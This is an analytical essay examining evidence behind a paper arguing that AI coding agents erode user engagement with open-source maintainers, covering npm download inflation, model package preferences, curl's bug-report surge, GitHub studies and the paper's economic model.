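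Automated installs made up a large share of package downloads long before coding agents. When npm had roughly 12 million users, its co-founder Laurie Voss calculated that the average user had installed 1,000 packages in a week. But most people installed very few packages, while some build machines installed tens or hundreds of thousands each, according to Voss's comment quoted in Sonatype's *What Can We Learn From 200 Billion JavaScript Downloads*. Downloads per user were also rising by 2016, when npm reported steady growth in the number of packages that each internet address downloaded.

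Coding agents can inflate download counts further. Suppose a developer changes her project ten times a week, and each change triggers a test on a fresh machine that installs Tailwind. She accounts for ten downloads a week. If she makes 40 changes a week with an agent, she accounts for 40 downloads but is still one user. If she also has the agent start a few throwaway projects to try out ideas, each can install Tailwind again.

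*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI coding tools had brought a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. The extra apps still need packages, so they raise download counts even if hardly anyone opens them.

A package can collect downloads even if it offers nothing. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that AI models kept generating instructions to install "huggingface-cli", a Python package that did not exist. He published a harmless package under that name, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months (Willison, 2024). Mirrors and bots probably made some of those downloads, but nobody could have chosen the package for its quality or reputation.

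Automated downloads are hard to separate from human ones. npm wrote that bot filtering is "never totally accurate" and decided not to try. Coding agents make the problem worse because they run the same install command a person would type, so the registry receives the same request.

Tailwind's human audience may still have grown. Some of the extra downloads surely come from people who are building their first website with an AI tool, and they are users in one sense even if they have never heard of Tailwind. The rise in downloads is therefore reasonable evidence that more projects are installing the package, which is the main point the January paper's argument requires it to support. But downloads don't measure how many people are behind those projects, so dividing questions by downloads does not give a rate of engagement per person.

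### The experiments with coding models

A better test would follow many packages and check whether those that AI models favour gain downloads without gaining attention. The experiments that Learner mentioned in the Financial Times were meant to do this. Koren described them more fully in April 2026 on the Practical AI podcast, in the episode *Agentic Coding and the Economics of Open Source*. He called the results preliminary and said they belonged to "a new part of the paper", meant to show whether Tailwind is typical of packages for building web pages.

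The researchers began with a representative sample of 100 very popular websites. For each, they prepared a description of what the site does, without naming any technology or brand, and had an AI model check that it named none. They then asked several older and newer AI models from different companies to build each site from scratch. The only technical instruction was to install packages through npm. Once a model had installed its packages, the researchers stopped it and recorded them. Koren said they used seven models, which would give 700 lists of packages. Learner, writing in July, said they used six models.

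Tailwind appeared on almost all the lists. The other choices depended on what a site needed, such as a map, a calendar or a chat box, and varied between models. Because the models came out at different times, the researchers could see when a package began to be recommended for more of the 100 sites. They compared this with the package's weekly npm downloads and GitHub stars over roughly 2025, treating the stars as a sign of human attention.

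Koren said on Practical AI that packages had three to five million more downloads a week for each additional site for which models recommended them. He put this at about 3 to 5 percent of the typical package's downloads. Stars did not rise in the same way, and often fell.

The two download figures are hard to reconcile with the word "typical". If three million downloads are 3 percent of the total, the package has 100 million downloads a week, which only the most popular npm packages reach. Koren may have used an average raised by a few very popular packages, or he may have been speaking loosely. He gave no margins of error and did not say how many packages he compared.

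Koren described the work as a controlled experiment. That is fair for the first half, in which the researchers decided what to ask each model. They had no control over the downloads and stars in the second half, and a package's popularity could have led models to recommend it, rather than the reverse. Models learn from existing code and text, so a package that was catching on in 2024 would probably appear in the recommendations of models released in 2025, and its downloads might have kept climbing without them. The researchers could test this by checking whether downloads were already rising faster before each model's release. Koren did not mention such a check in the interview.

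The result for stars matters more to the January paper's argument, and whether stars stayed flat or fell makes a great difference. A hypothetical package might have 100 installations and 10 new stars a week, all from people.

| Invented figures | Installations by people | Installations by agents | New stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Agents add to human use | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Agents replace some human use | 60 | 90 | 6 |

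Downloads rise by half in both later cases. In the first, the same people install and star the package as before, so the maintainer has lost nothing. AI has drawn attention away only in the second. Koren said that stars "are zero or they actually fall", which is consistent with both cases. How much this supports the claim that vibe coding reduces engagement depends on the size of the fall and how sure the researchers are of it.

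New stars could also decline because most developers already know a package. People star a project only once, usually when they discover it. Models tend to recommend these well-known packages, so unless an analysis adjusts for a package's age and fame, this decline would look like an effect of AI.

Still, these experiments are the most direct evidence so far on the link the January text leaves open. The download result is large enough that AI tools are likely driving some of the growth. The experiments provide little evidence about other forms of engagement, since stars don't measure documentation visits or bug reports. For now, the numbers come only from Koren's spoken account.

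### Which packages AI tools choose

AI tools often choose the same few products when users don't specify any. Amplifying (2026), a company that helps makers of developer tools get coding agents to use their products, tested this in a February study of Claude Code. *Claude Chose Vercel 100% of the Time. That Should Terrify You* gives some of the figures, from 2,430 responses to requests that did not say which tools to use. Claude Code picked shadcn/ui 90.1 percent of the time for page components and Stripe 91.4 percent of the time for payments. For deploying JavaScript projects, it picked the hosting company Vercel every time.

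The shadcn/ui result matters for Tailwind because shadcn/ui's components use Tailwind for styling. An agent that picks shadcn/ui will normally install Tailwind too, so Tailwind's downloads can rise even when the developer chose neither package.

In the study, Claude Code never picked Express, a package for running web servers, although Express is among the most downloaded packages on npm. Its downloads must come largely from older projects, their automated tests and other packages that include it. High downloads are a poor guide to what agents choose now, at least for Claude Code. The study covers one agent at one time, and a newer version could pick different packages.

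Better evidence on the consequences comes from GitHub Copilot, an earlier tool that at first suggested code as a developer typed. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, a language popular with statisticians. Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, used this difference to study, over 36 months, 1,351 packages that exist in both languages. The paper dates Copilot's arrival to October 2021, when access jumped from fewer than 5,000 people to about 100,000 within a month. It compares changes in the Python versions with changes in the less affected R versions, a form of difference-in-differences.

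| Measure for the Python versions, relative to R | All packages | The quarter that other projects relied on most |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | +10.3% | +8.8% |
| Forks | +2.6% | +5.4% |
| New dependents a month | No detectable change | +0.219 |

A fork is a copy of a project on GitHub, which developers often make before changing the code. A dependent is another project that formally lists the package as a requirement. Across the whole sample, downloads rose by a tenth without a detectable rise in the number of dependents. This is a good reason not to treat downloads as a measure of adoption, let alone engagement.

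The data on forks fit the January paper's argument less well, because forks also rose, though only a quarter as much as downloads. AI seems to have brought packages slightly more engagement of this kind, at least with a tool that completes lines of code. This may be because developers using the early Copilot still saw the name of each package it suggested and had to accept the suggestion. Batikas points out that an agent can write the list of required packages itself, and so expects agents to concentrate package choices further.

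The concentration was already measurable after Copilot arrived, when Python projects spread their package choices less evenly than R projects did. Batikas equates the difference to losing 28 of 961 packages. When asked to complete real import statements, the lines that bring a package into a program, models of Copilot's type suggested the most relied-on quarter of packages 2.33 times as often. A test using a fake launch date in October 2020 found no effect, and a comparison of two other languages, Rust and Haskell, gave a similar result.

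The size of the download effect is somewhat surprising. A hundred thousand people were a small part of all Python programmers and could hardly have raised downloads by a tenth by themselves. Most of the effect presumably came later, as Copilot spread, and some may reflect other ways Python was pulling ahead of R.

AI tools don't always choose established packages. Snyk's *LLMs resurrecting open source dormant majority* describes a model recommending gorilla/sessions, a Go package that its maintainers had archived and stopped updating. Such recommendations could increase downloads without benefiting any active maintainer. Snyk, a security company, offers this as a warning, but one example can't show how common the problem is.

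Models also still recommend packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five current models and found 104 invented names that all five produced, 88 for Python and 16 for npm. About 1 percent of invented names became real packages within six months, and at least 23 names that the models suggest had once been used for malware, which the registries removed. The shared errors suggest that the models learned similar patterns from similar training data. If so, their correct recommendations probably overlap too, and a package that one model often recommends is likely to be installed through several.

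### Do higher counts bring in people?

Inflated downloads might still help maintainers if they attracted human users. A developer choosing between two chart packages may well take the one with more downloads or stars, assuming that other people have already tried it. Agents' installs would then bring back part of the lost engagement.

Two field experiments by Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, suggest that this effect is small, at least for obscure packages. In the first, they randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages with public code on GitHub to receive extra stars in May 2023. Acquaintances starred all 100, and the researchers bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of them from an online vendor. The median package starred only by acquaintances gained 19 more stars than the untreated packages, and the median package that also received bought stars gained 69 more.

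Neither group gained a detectable number of downloads over the following months. Forks, pull requests, reported issues and new releases did not change measurably either, and the stars did not lead to more stars.

In the second experiment, a script inflated the download counts of 4,814 randomly chosen Python packages by downloading each one 100 times in early June 2023. Another 19,102 packages served for comparison. The median treated package gained 83 downloads relative to the comparison packages while the script was running, then gained nothing further. Activity on the treated packages' GitHub pages did not increase.

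The script also shows that a download labeled "human" may not come from a person. Shen and Sood counted only human downloads, which excluded those made by known bots. Their script's downloads passed this filter, as they had intended, because it used a normal installation tool. Downloads by a coding agent using the same tool would pass too.

The second experiment is a weak test of whether download counts attract people. npm shows the counts prominently, but PyPI, the Python registry, did not display them on its package pages, so a developer would have had to look them up elsewhere. The increase was also small in absolute terms, far smaller than the one an AI model's recommendation seems to bring.

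The statistical results also don't rule out real effects. For average downloads, the second experiment could reliably detect only an increase of about 83 percent or more, because a few packages have enormous download counts that vary from week to week. The test of the median was much more sensitive and could detect about one extra download beyond the 100 from the script. It is unclear how large that is in relative terms, because the paper gives the median as about 20 downloads in one place and 23,900 in another. The second number is probably a mistake, since it is very close to the number of packages in the sample, 23,916.

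Shen, Sood and Weitzel again report no detectable effects in the journal version. They studied small packages in 2023 and cannot rule out that a long, heavy campaign would work. Tailwind differs from those packages because most web developers have already heard of it, so they learn little from a higher download count.

The experiments weaken one possible reply to the January paper, that agents' downloads will make up for lost engagement by making packages look popular. They do not test whether a high download count helps a maintainer get a job or a sponsor. The stars in the first experiment came from people who had been asked or paid to give them, so the experiments do not show that freely given stars are worthless as a sign of attention.

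Agents may respond to star and download counts differently from human developers. Shen and Sood think developers resist inflated counts partly because a bad package wastes their time, so they look at the code and documentation first. An agent that installs packages with little human oversight may skip that step. Shen and Sood propose giving agents a choice of packages with different star and download counts to see whether the counts affect which one they pick. If they do, installations by agents could make a package more attractive to other agents, and its downloads could keep growing without any new person choosing it.

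## Bug reports, pull requests and contact with maintainers

Koren and colleagues assume that people who use a package through AI report fewer bugs and deal less with its maintainers, but they measure neither. Their only related figure is that 20 percent of curl's security reports in 2025 were AI-generated "slop", which is contact that the maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, didn't want.

Later evidence from curl and other projects shows more reports and proposed changes, many of them made with AI. Ordinary users may still be contacting maintainers less, but most of these counts wouldn't show it because they don't separate those users from people or programs that search the code for faults.

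### curl's security reports

From April 2019, the curl project paid people who found security faults in its code. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026. By then, fewer than 5 percent of the reports described real vulnerabilities, according to *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). "We have to try to brake the flood in order not to drown", Stenberg said in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

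Reports to curl became more frequent in 2026, and their quality improved. Stenberg wrote in his 11 April email update, *Daniel's week* (2026), that reports were arriving a little over twice as often as in 2025, that most reporters had used AI, and that the quality was high. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that by late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Liu and colleagues put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at around 16 percent by April. If the number of reports doubled while the confirmed share more than tripled, curl was receiving reports of real vulnerabilities at least six times as often as before.

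People kept sending reports after the payments stopped, so money can't have been the only attraction. The reason the quality improved is less clear. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who sent junk reports, but AI models were also getting better at finding faults. The project also changed its reporting system twice, moving to GitHub and then back to HackerOne on 1 March (*curl security moves again*, 2026). Stenberg dates the improvement in quality to about the same month.

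These reports come largely from people looking for vulnerabilities, so they are weak evidence of how often curl's users get in touch. But some of them raise points that a confused user might once have raised. Stenberg noted in April that many reports turned out to concern ordinary bugs and, in several recent cases, unclear documentation.

The extra contact has also taken up a great deal of the curl maintainers' time. Stenberg wrote in May that he spent almost all his days checking reports, writing fixes and drafting public warnings, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, but did not expect anything significant to change. Such contact improves the software but does not necessarily bring the maintainer any of the income that the January paper is concerned with.

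### Pull requests and activity on GitHub

Some projects have responded to AI-written contributions by refusing outside help. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes a toolkit for building online whiteboards, announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, complained that many AI-generated pull requests showed a poor understanding of the code and that the people submitting them rarely followed up.

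AI also reduces contact in a case like this, but for a different reason from the one in the January paper. The maintainer withdraws because too many people are getting in touch, which shuts out careful contributors along with careless ones. A later fall in tldraw's accepted outside contributions would therefore not show whether its users had lost interest.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that the total number of code changes on GitHub was on course to grow from about 1 billion in 2025 to 14 billion in 2026. But most code changes involve no contact with anyone else's project. If a developer's agent saves 50 changes to her own website, the total rises by 50 without any maintainer hearing from her.

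GitHub's 2024 survey data are more directly relevant. According to Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, more than a third of contributors to the ten most popular open-source projects made their first contribution after signing up for GitHub Copilot. Many people with access to AI therefore still contributed to other people's projects, but the data don't show that Copilot was the reason, since popular projects always attract newcomers and many programmers were signing up for Copilot at the time.

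### Bug reports at 101 projects

Liu and colleagues come closest to counting bug reports over time. They started with the 100 most-starred GitHub projects in each of eight programming languages and kept the 376 that had between 500 and 4,000 issues from January 2024 to September 2026, including at least one in 2026. They then drew 100 of these at random and added the Linux kernel. An AI model picked out 120,918 bug reports from 171,819 records and searched each report and its discussion for signs that someone had used AI. A second model repeated the labelling, and three reviewers settled the disagreements.

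They found 3,000 reports that involved AI. The last column below is a calculation from their counts and rounded percentages.

| Period | Reports involving AI | Share of all reports | All reports per month (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 292 | 0.7% | 3,500 |
| 2025 | 769 | 1.9% | 3,400 |
| January to September 2026 | 1,939 | about 5% | 4,300 |

AI's share of bug reports reached 11.1 percent in September 2026. Liu and colleagues describe the total number of reports as relatively stable, but their figures imply that monthly reports rose by at least 10 percent in 2026, even allowing for rounding, and that reports with no sign of AI rose by at least 6 percent. Bug reports at these projects have therefore not collapsed as questions on Stack Overflow did.

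This is evidence against a general disappearance of bug reports, but it has weaknesses as a test of the January paper. Projects popular enough to be chosen in 2026 had probably been gaining users, so they should have been getting more reports anyway. The study has no count of users, so reports per user could have fallen while the total rose. Some of the reports with no sign of AI will also have come from people who used it without mentioning it.

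In 2,508 of the 3,000 reports that involved AI, a person had run into a problem and then used AI to diagnose it, suggest a fix or write it up. About 70 percent of these problems came up in normal use of the software, compared with 66 percent of those in reports without visible AI. So developers who use AI still notice faults and tell maintainers about them. But using AI to write up a bug is different from letting an agent choose and install the package, and the study doesn't record how reporters came to use the software.

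In another 396 reports, AI found the suspected bug itself. There were 23 in 2025 and 372 in the first nine months of 2026. About half came from reading the source code and 14 percent from using the software. Maintainers replied to fewer than one in five within 30 days. Projects closed 160 of them within 90 days. Of those, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of the 96 had no comments. Such reports add to the issue count but produce hardly any contact between people.

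Maintainers took an average of 2 actions, such as asking for information or testing the fault, on a bug report without visible AI use, and 0.46 more on a comparable report that a person wrote with AI help. They were about as likely to confirm the bug in either case. However, they rejected 8 of 34 AI-generated reproducers (the code or steps meant to trigger a fault), or 24 percent, compared with 5 percent of other reproducers.

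Liu and colleagues studied only public bug reports, which leaves out two kinds of contact with maintainers. Researchers often send security reports privately, as they do to curl, so the study misses much of that surge. It also excludes feature requests, support questions and documentation suggestions, which made up most or all of the 50,901 records that were not bug reports. Beginners are more likely to ask a question than to diagnose a bug, so the excluded records may be the best place to look for them. Because the data are public, another team could count support questions by quarter at the same 101 projects.

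### AI chats and later activity

Fang and colleagues collected 13,360 chat sessions between developers and AI coding tools from September 2024 to March 2026. The developers had used a program called SpecStory to save the chats as text files, which they uploaded to GitHub with their code. The researchers linked the chats to each project's history. After they removed inaccessible and trivial projects, 1,240 projects remained.

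For a before-and-after comparison, they used the 608 projects whose first recorded chat came after the project appeared on GitHub.

| Average per project | Before the first AI chat | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues opened | 3.6 | 0.8 | No |
| Pull requests opened | 5.1 | 6.3 | Yes |
| Issues as a share of both | 29.6% | 19.2% | Yes |
| Comments per issue or pull request | 1.4 | 2.0 | No |

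The apparently large fall in issues is hard to interpret because the typical project had none in either period, and the periods before and after the first chat differ in length. Comparing the share of issues avoids the problem of unequal periods. But when Fang and colleagues modelled activity month by month, allowing for the trend before adoption, they found no reliable change in issues or pull requests.

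Even a clear fall in issues would be weak evidence for the January paper's claim, which is about a package's users, who work on other projects. In this study, the people who adopted AI were the projects' own developers. About 90 percent of the sampled projects dated from 2025 or later, and the typical one had a single active contributor. In such a project, many issues are probably items on the developer's own to-do list. If she starts giving those tasks directly to an AI tool, the issue count falls even if outsiders write to her as often as before.

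In the chats, which maintainers don't see, developers reported an error to the AI tool in 24 percent of sessions and asked for an explanation in 19 percent. Some of these exchanges may have replaced a public question or an issue, but many must have concerned the developer's own code, which no package maintainer would have heard about anyway. Researchers could estimate how many replaced public contact by checking how many of the reported errors came from an outside package.

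Nearly all the sessions (98.9 percent) preceded a change to the project, but the method almost guarantees this because a chat could enter the sample only if someone had uploaded the file that recorded it.

Fang and colleagues also surveyed developers from these projects. Of the 25 who replied, 80 percent said AI support made them more comfortable about making a first contribution to open source, and 68 percent felt more confident about approaching projects they had hesitated to join. If they act on this confidence, AI could bring some maintainers more contact. But only about 4 percent of the 589 developers invited replied, and everyone invited had already used AI tools on a public project.

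### Copilot and experienced developers

Xu and colleagues studied what happened to Microsoft-owned projects when Copilot, a much simpler AI tool, arrived. Copilot's technical preview in June 2021 officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022. They chose Microsoft because its employees were among the few people with early access.

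Pull requests rose by 4.3 percent in the supported languages relative to the others. Contributors also made 2.4 percent more changes to their pull requests after submitting them, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign that the original code needed more work.

They then followed 1,699 individual contributors, whom they divided into quarters by the number of commits each had made before Copilot.

| Contributors, by earlier commits | Commits | Pull requests opened | Pull requests reviewed |
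|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

The study's "core" contributors are the most active quarter. Their commits fell by a statistically significant 19 percent. Their reviews rose by 6.5 percent, but this rise is not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.086), and the plausible range runs from a fall of 1 percent to a rise of 14 percent. There is firmer evidence that they reviewed code in more projects, with an increase of about 5 percent.

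Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot let less experienced people submit more code and left the experts to check it. The table is consistent with that, but regression to the mean could also explain the pattern in commits. People who are unusually active or inactive one year tend to be closer to their usual level the next. Sorting contributors by their earlier commits would therefore produce such a pattern even without Copilot, unless the study compared each quarter of contributors only with equally active people using other languages. The paper describes separate estimates for each group, but its published equation has no term for how the activity of busy contributors in the comparison languages changed. The 19 percent figure may therefore overstate Copilot's effect.

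A 2024 study cited by Fang and colleagues gives some support to the broader pattern. In it, Song, Agarwal and Wen found that Copilot could increase participation in open-source projects but might also lengthen the time needed to combine everyone's work.

If Xu and colleagues are right, early AI assistance gave experienced maintainers more contact with contributors, at least through pull requests. The result may not carry over to vibe coding, since developers using the early Copilot still saw which packages they used. The sample also included only contributors who had taken part in more than three of the Microsoft projects, so it excludes people who use a package for one task and report a single bug. That is the kind of contact that would disappear, according to the January paper.

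### Newcomers whom projects no longer see

The staff of stdlib, a JavaScript library for numerical computing, spent seven weeks interviewing more than a hundred maintainers, contributors and users in and around their project as part of a US National Science Foundation training programme. Under the programme's rules, they could not promote stdlib or defend its decisions. Averick, who works there, reports that interviewees repeatedly said AI was changing how they found projects, got help and contributed.

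Averick argues that getting stuck used to connect newcomers with a project's community. A newcomer who couldn't get something to work had to ask in public, which made the community aware of her. The reply showed her that there were people behind the software and that she could join them. Now an AI tool solves her problem in private, so the community never learns about her, and she may never learn that it exists.

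This kind of loss would not show up in a count of good bug reports. Suppose 100 beginners a year ask a project simple questions, and two of them eventually become regular contributors. If AI answers all 100, the maintainers save many hours in the first year and may feel better off. They would notice the missing contributors only years later, when someone retires and nobody is ready to take over.

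The argument is plausible, but Averick gives no count of newcomers at stdlib and doesn't say how many interviewees raised the theme. The numbers in her article come from elsewhere, mainly Stack Overflow and Grafana, where the number of people joining the community fell sharply in one quarter. Interviews also have trouble reaching newcomers who never contact the project, since it can hardly invite people it doesn't know about. And some of the beginners who now ask an AI tool would have given up without it, so the project loses nothing when they stay silent and may gain users.

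Averick also repeats a caution from the Grafana presentation, where David Allen and Amanda Wagner described AI as speeding up the decline of already fragile communities. If so, projects that were good at welcoming newcomers before AI should have lost fewer of them. Other projects could check this against their own records.

### Maintainers who say AI has helped

Several maintainers who complained about AI reports have since found them useful. When curl ended its bug bounty, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to an etn.se article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In May he saw the fixes as the good side of the pressure. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project, but no vulnerability found in the past few years had been worse than medium severity.

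Liu and colleagues give two more examples. Mozilla confirmed and fixed vulnerabilities that AI had found in Firefox, with test cases that reproduced them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, said that low-quality AI submissions had given way to "real reports".

Maintainers also use AI to deal with the reports they receive. In the 101 projects, the share of maintainers' replies that involved AI rose from 0.07 percent in 2024 to 3.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Bots wrote about two-thirds of these replies, and five projects accounted for most of the 2026 total. AI also saved Adam Wathan work on Tailwind, where he used Claude Code to add routine features.

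These benefits mostly concern code quality and maintenance time. They don't replace the customers, job offers or new colleagues that a maintainer might gain from contact with users. The examples also come from well-known projects with experienced people to sort the good reports from the bad, and Stenberg works on curl full-time. A volunteer who maintains a small package at weekends may benefit less from the same reports.

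### How reports can rise while users go quiet

Both trends can happen at the same project. For example, a hypothetical package could double its users in two years because AI tools start installing it.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the package directly | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| People who use it through AI | 0 | 12,000 |
| Issues from direct users | 100 | 80 |
| Issues from people who use it through AI | 0 | 12 |
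| Issues from programs searching for bugs | 0 | 60 |
| All issues | 100 | 152 |
| Human issues per 1,000 users | 10 | 4.6 |

The maintainer sees 52 percent more issues and reasonably complains of being overwhelmed, even though reports per user have fallen by more than half. Someone could conclude that engagement had grown or collapsed, depending on whether they looked only at the issue tracker or only at the last row.

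The last row exaggerates the loss. The number of issues written by people fell only from 100 to 92, because most people who use the package through AI are new users. If they would never have used it otherwise, the maintainer loses nothing when they don't file issues. The loss comes from the 2,000 people who switched from direct use. Together they used to file about 20 issues a year, and at the rate of other AI users they now file two.

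Reports per user can therefore fall because existing users report less or because new users arrive who rarely report, and only the first supports the January paper. None of the studies above follows a package's users as they take up AI, so they can't show which of these happened.

### Counting human reports per user

The number of issues written by people per active user, compared within each project before and after those users adopt AI, would settle the matter. Both the issues and the users are difficult to count. Downloads can't stand in for users because automated installations inflate them. Counting the issues requires a definition of "written by people". The most useful one would include every problem that a person ran into while using the software, even if AI wrote the text, and exclude problems that a program found by reading the code.

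Public GitHub data would allow a reasonable attempt at measuring whether developers contact maintainers more or less often after adopting coding agents. Researchers could pick a few hundred packages, then list the public projects that include them and the developers who work on those projects. Traces such as instruction files for coding agents would show roughly when each developer adopted an agent. Researchers could then count the issues and pull requests each developer sent to the packages she uses in the year before adoption and the year after. Developers who adopted agents later would serve as the comparison group, as in the difference-in-differences studies of Stack Overflow.

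If the January paper is right, early adopters' reports should fall relative to later adopters'. The fall should be largest for packages that the agent added, because the developer may not know she is using them. If there is no such fall, that would suggest that people who use agents still report bugs, and that maintainers' main problem is the volume of machine-generated reports.

The sample would have to be large, because most users never file an issue. If 1 percent of developers report a problem to a given package each year, researchers would need about 15,000 in each group for a good chance of detecting a drop to 0.7 percent. They would also miss the purest vibe coders, who build software with an AI service and have never had a GitHub account, though most of these people would not have filed a bug report before AI either.

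## How the paper turns falling engagement into a forecast

Nobody has measured how much less AI users engage with the packages behind their software, so Koren and colleagues assume in their model that a person who uses a package through AI gives its maintainer nothing (Assumption 3). Their forecast of fewer packages depends on this assumption far more than on any data about Stack Overflow or Tailwind.

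### From users' choices to the maintainer's reward

Each user in the model picks a package and then chooses between using it directly and using it through an AI tool. The share who choose AI is *v*:

$$v = \frac{\zeta^{\theta}}{1 + \zeta^{\theta}}$$

Here ζ is how productive AI use is compared with direct use, and θ measures how readily users switch to the more productive way. If the two are equally productive (ζ = 1), half the users choose AI. If θ = 3, the share reaches 70 percent once AI use is a third more productive.

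Assumption 3 then sets the maintainer's average reward per user, π:

$$\pi = \bar{\pi}\,(1 - v)$$

π̄ is the reward per user when everyone uses the package directly. Suppose 100 direct users are worth $1 each to a maintainer, in money or in reputation. If 70 of them switch to AI, the reward falls from $100 to $30.

The number of published packages falls in the same proportion. A developer in the model publishes a package only if the reward covers a fixed cost of sharing it. If the total reward from users falls to 30 percent of its old level, it can support only 30 percent as many packages. Those packages earn as much on average as before because they have fewer competitors.

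The model also fixes the total number of users, which may overstate the harm from AI. If a package keeps its 100 direct users and gains 233 new ones through AI, *v* is 0.7 but the maintainer has lost nothing. The model counts this as a 70 percent loss because it assumes that every AI user would otherwise have used some package directly.

### The example with 70 percent of users on AI

AI also makes software cheaper to build, which encourages developers to start projects. Koren and colleagues work through an example with *v* = 0.7 and θ = 3. In the model, having AI as an option multiplies the usefulness of existing packages by

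$$u = (1 - v)^{-1/\theta} = 0.3^{-1/3} \approx 1.49$$

Existing software makes up a third of what goes into new software (β = 1/3), and labour makes up the rest. The cost of building something new therefore falls by about 12 percent (1.49^(−1/3) ≈ 0.875), while the reward falls by 70 percent.

To compare the two effects, the model assumes that developers keep starting projects until the expected reward only just covers the cost. The number of new projects, which economists call entry, then stays at its old level or above if

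$$\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{a} u^{\beta} \ge 1, \qquad a = 1 + \frac{\beta}{\sigma} - \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

π₀ is the reward per user before AI. σ measures how readily users switch between packages, and γ measures how evenly quality is spread across projects. With the paper's values, *a* is about 1.11. It is above 1 because a lower reward hurts developers twice: they earn less per user, and they have fewer published packages to build on.

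Substituting the formula for *u* and rearranging gives the largest fall in reward that entry can withstand:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \ge (1 - v)^{\omega}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\beta}{\theta a} = \frac{1/3}{3 \times 1.11} \approx 0.1$$

Since 0.3 to the power of 0.1 is about 0.89, the reward can fall by at most 11 percent. Under Assumption 3, it falls by more than six times that much, which reduces entry to about 26 percent of its old level.

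### Where the numbers come from

Koren and colleagues use the Stack Overflow estimate and the Tailwind figures to argue that AI is diverting users. They use none of the engagement data in these calculations and instead take the model's parameters from other research.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Share of existing software in building new software | 1/3 | Studies of production in technology firms and other industries |
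| γ | How evenly quality is spread across projects | 3 | Distribution of GitHub stars, combined with σ |
| σ | How readily users switch between packages | 1.5 | Clements and Ohashi's 2005 study of video games and consoles |
| θ | How readily users switch between direct and AI use | 3 or 4 | Experiments on productivity with AI coding tools, and adoption rates |
| *v* | Share of users who choose AI | 0.7 | Chosen for the example |

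The paper uses GitHub stars, a form of engagement, only to measure how unequal projects are at one time, not whether attention is falling. The video-game study looked at how much a wider choice of games raised demand for consoles. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that no direct estimate exists for software packages, which they think are harder to substitute for one another than games are.

θ is also uncertain. It is calculated from a productivity gain and an adoption share, using the formula for *u*. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" cites experiments that found gains of 26 to 56 percent. A gain of 54 percent with 70 percent adoption gives θ = 2.8, which is the paper's estimate before rounding. But a gain of 26 percent gives a θ of about 1.5 if the adoption share is 29 percent, the share of Python functions that Daniotti and colleagues attributed to AI.

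That would hardly change the forecast for the number of packages, which follows almost directly from Assumption 3. But it would undo the prediction that users end up worse off. Under Assumption 3, users lose overall only if θ is greater than σ, meaning that people switch between direct and AI use more readily than between packages. If both are 1.5, the convenience of AI exactly offsets the smaller choice of packages.

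Koren and colleagues think it obvious that θ is larger, since both ways of using a package provide the same functions. They also cite how quickly developers adopted AI, but fast adoption could equally mean that AI tools are much more productive (a high ζ). They acknowledge this problem and call for data that could distinguish the two explanations.

### What Tailwind's figures would imply

Applying Assumption 3 to Tailwind shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of engagement measure. This is an illustration with one company's figures, which Koren and colleagues did not attempt. If the 40 percent fall in documentation visits represents the share of users lost to AI, *v* is 0.4. If the fall of nearly 80 percent in revenue does, *v* is 0.8. The paper's formula for entry, with θ = 3, is

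$$\frac{m}{m_0} = (1 - v)^{1 + \beta(1/\sigma - 1/\theta)/(1 - \beta/\gamma)} = (1 - v)^{1.125}$$

where *m* is the number of projects that developers start and *m*₀ is the number before AI. The other columns below come from the paper's matching formulas.

| Before AI = 100 | *v* | New projects | Published packages | Average quality | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Tailwind's visits | 0.4 | 56 | 60 | 98 | 83 |
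| The paper's example | 0.7 | 26 | 30 | 95 | 64 |
| Based on Tailwind's revenue | 0.8 | 16 | 20 | 94 | 55 |

The abstract of "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" predicts that both the availability and the quality of open-source software will fall. By these formulas, nearly all the damage is to availability. Even if 80 percent of users adopt AI, average quality falls by only about 6 percent.

The other parameters matter much less than *v*. Setting θ to 4 changes the two Tailwind results for new projects from 56 and 16 to 55 and 16. Doubling β to 2/3, which Koren and colleagues consider a plausible upper limit, gives 52 and 13. By comparison, switching between visits and revenue changes the result by a factor of more than three.

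Neither Tailwind figure is a good measure of *v*. The revenue loss has several possible causes besides lost readers, and the fall in visits is hard to interpret because the paper assumes a fixed number of users, while Tailwind's use was growing. Relative to that use, visits fell by about 80 percent, which would make *v* 0.8 even without the revenue figure, although the company still had 60 percent of its readers.

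Tailwind's experience also casts some doubt on Assumption 3. If reward were proportional to direct engagement, visits and revenue should have fallen by the same percentage, but revenue fell about twice as much.

### Does most open source depend on engagement?

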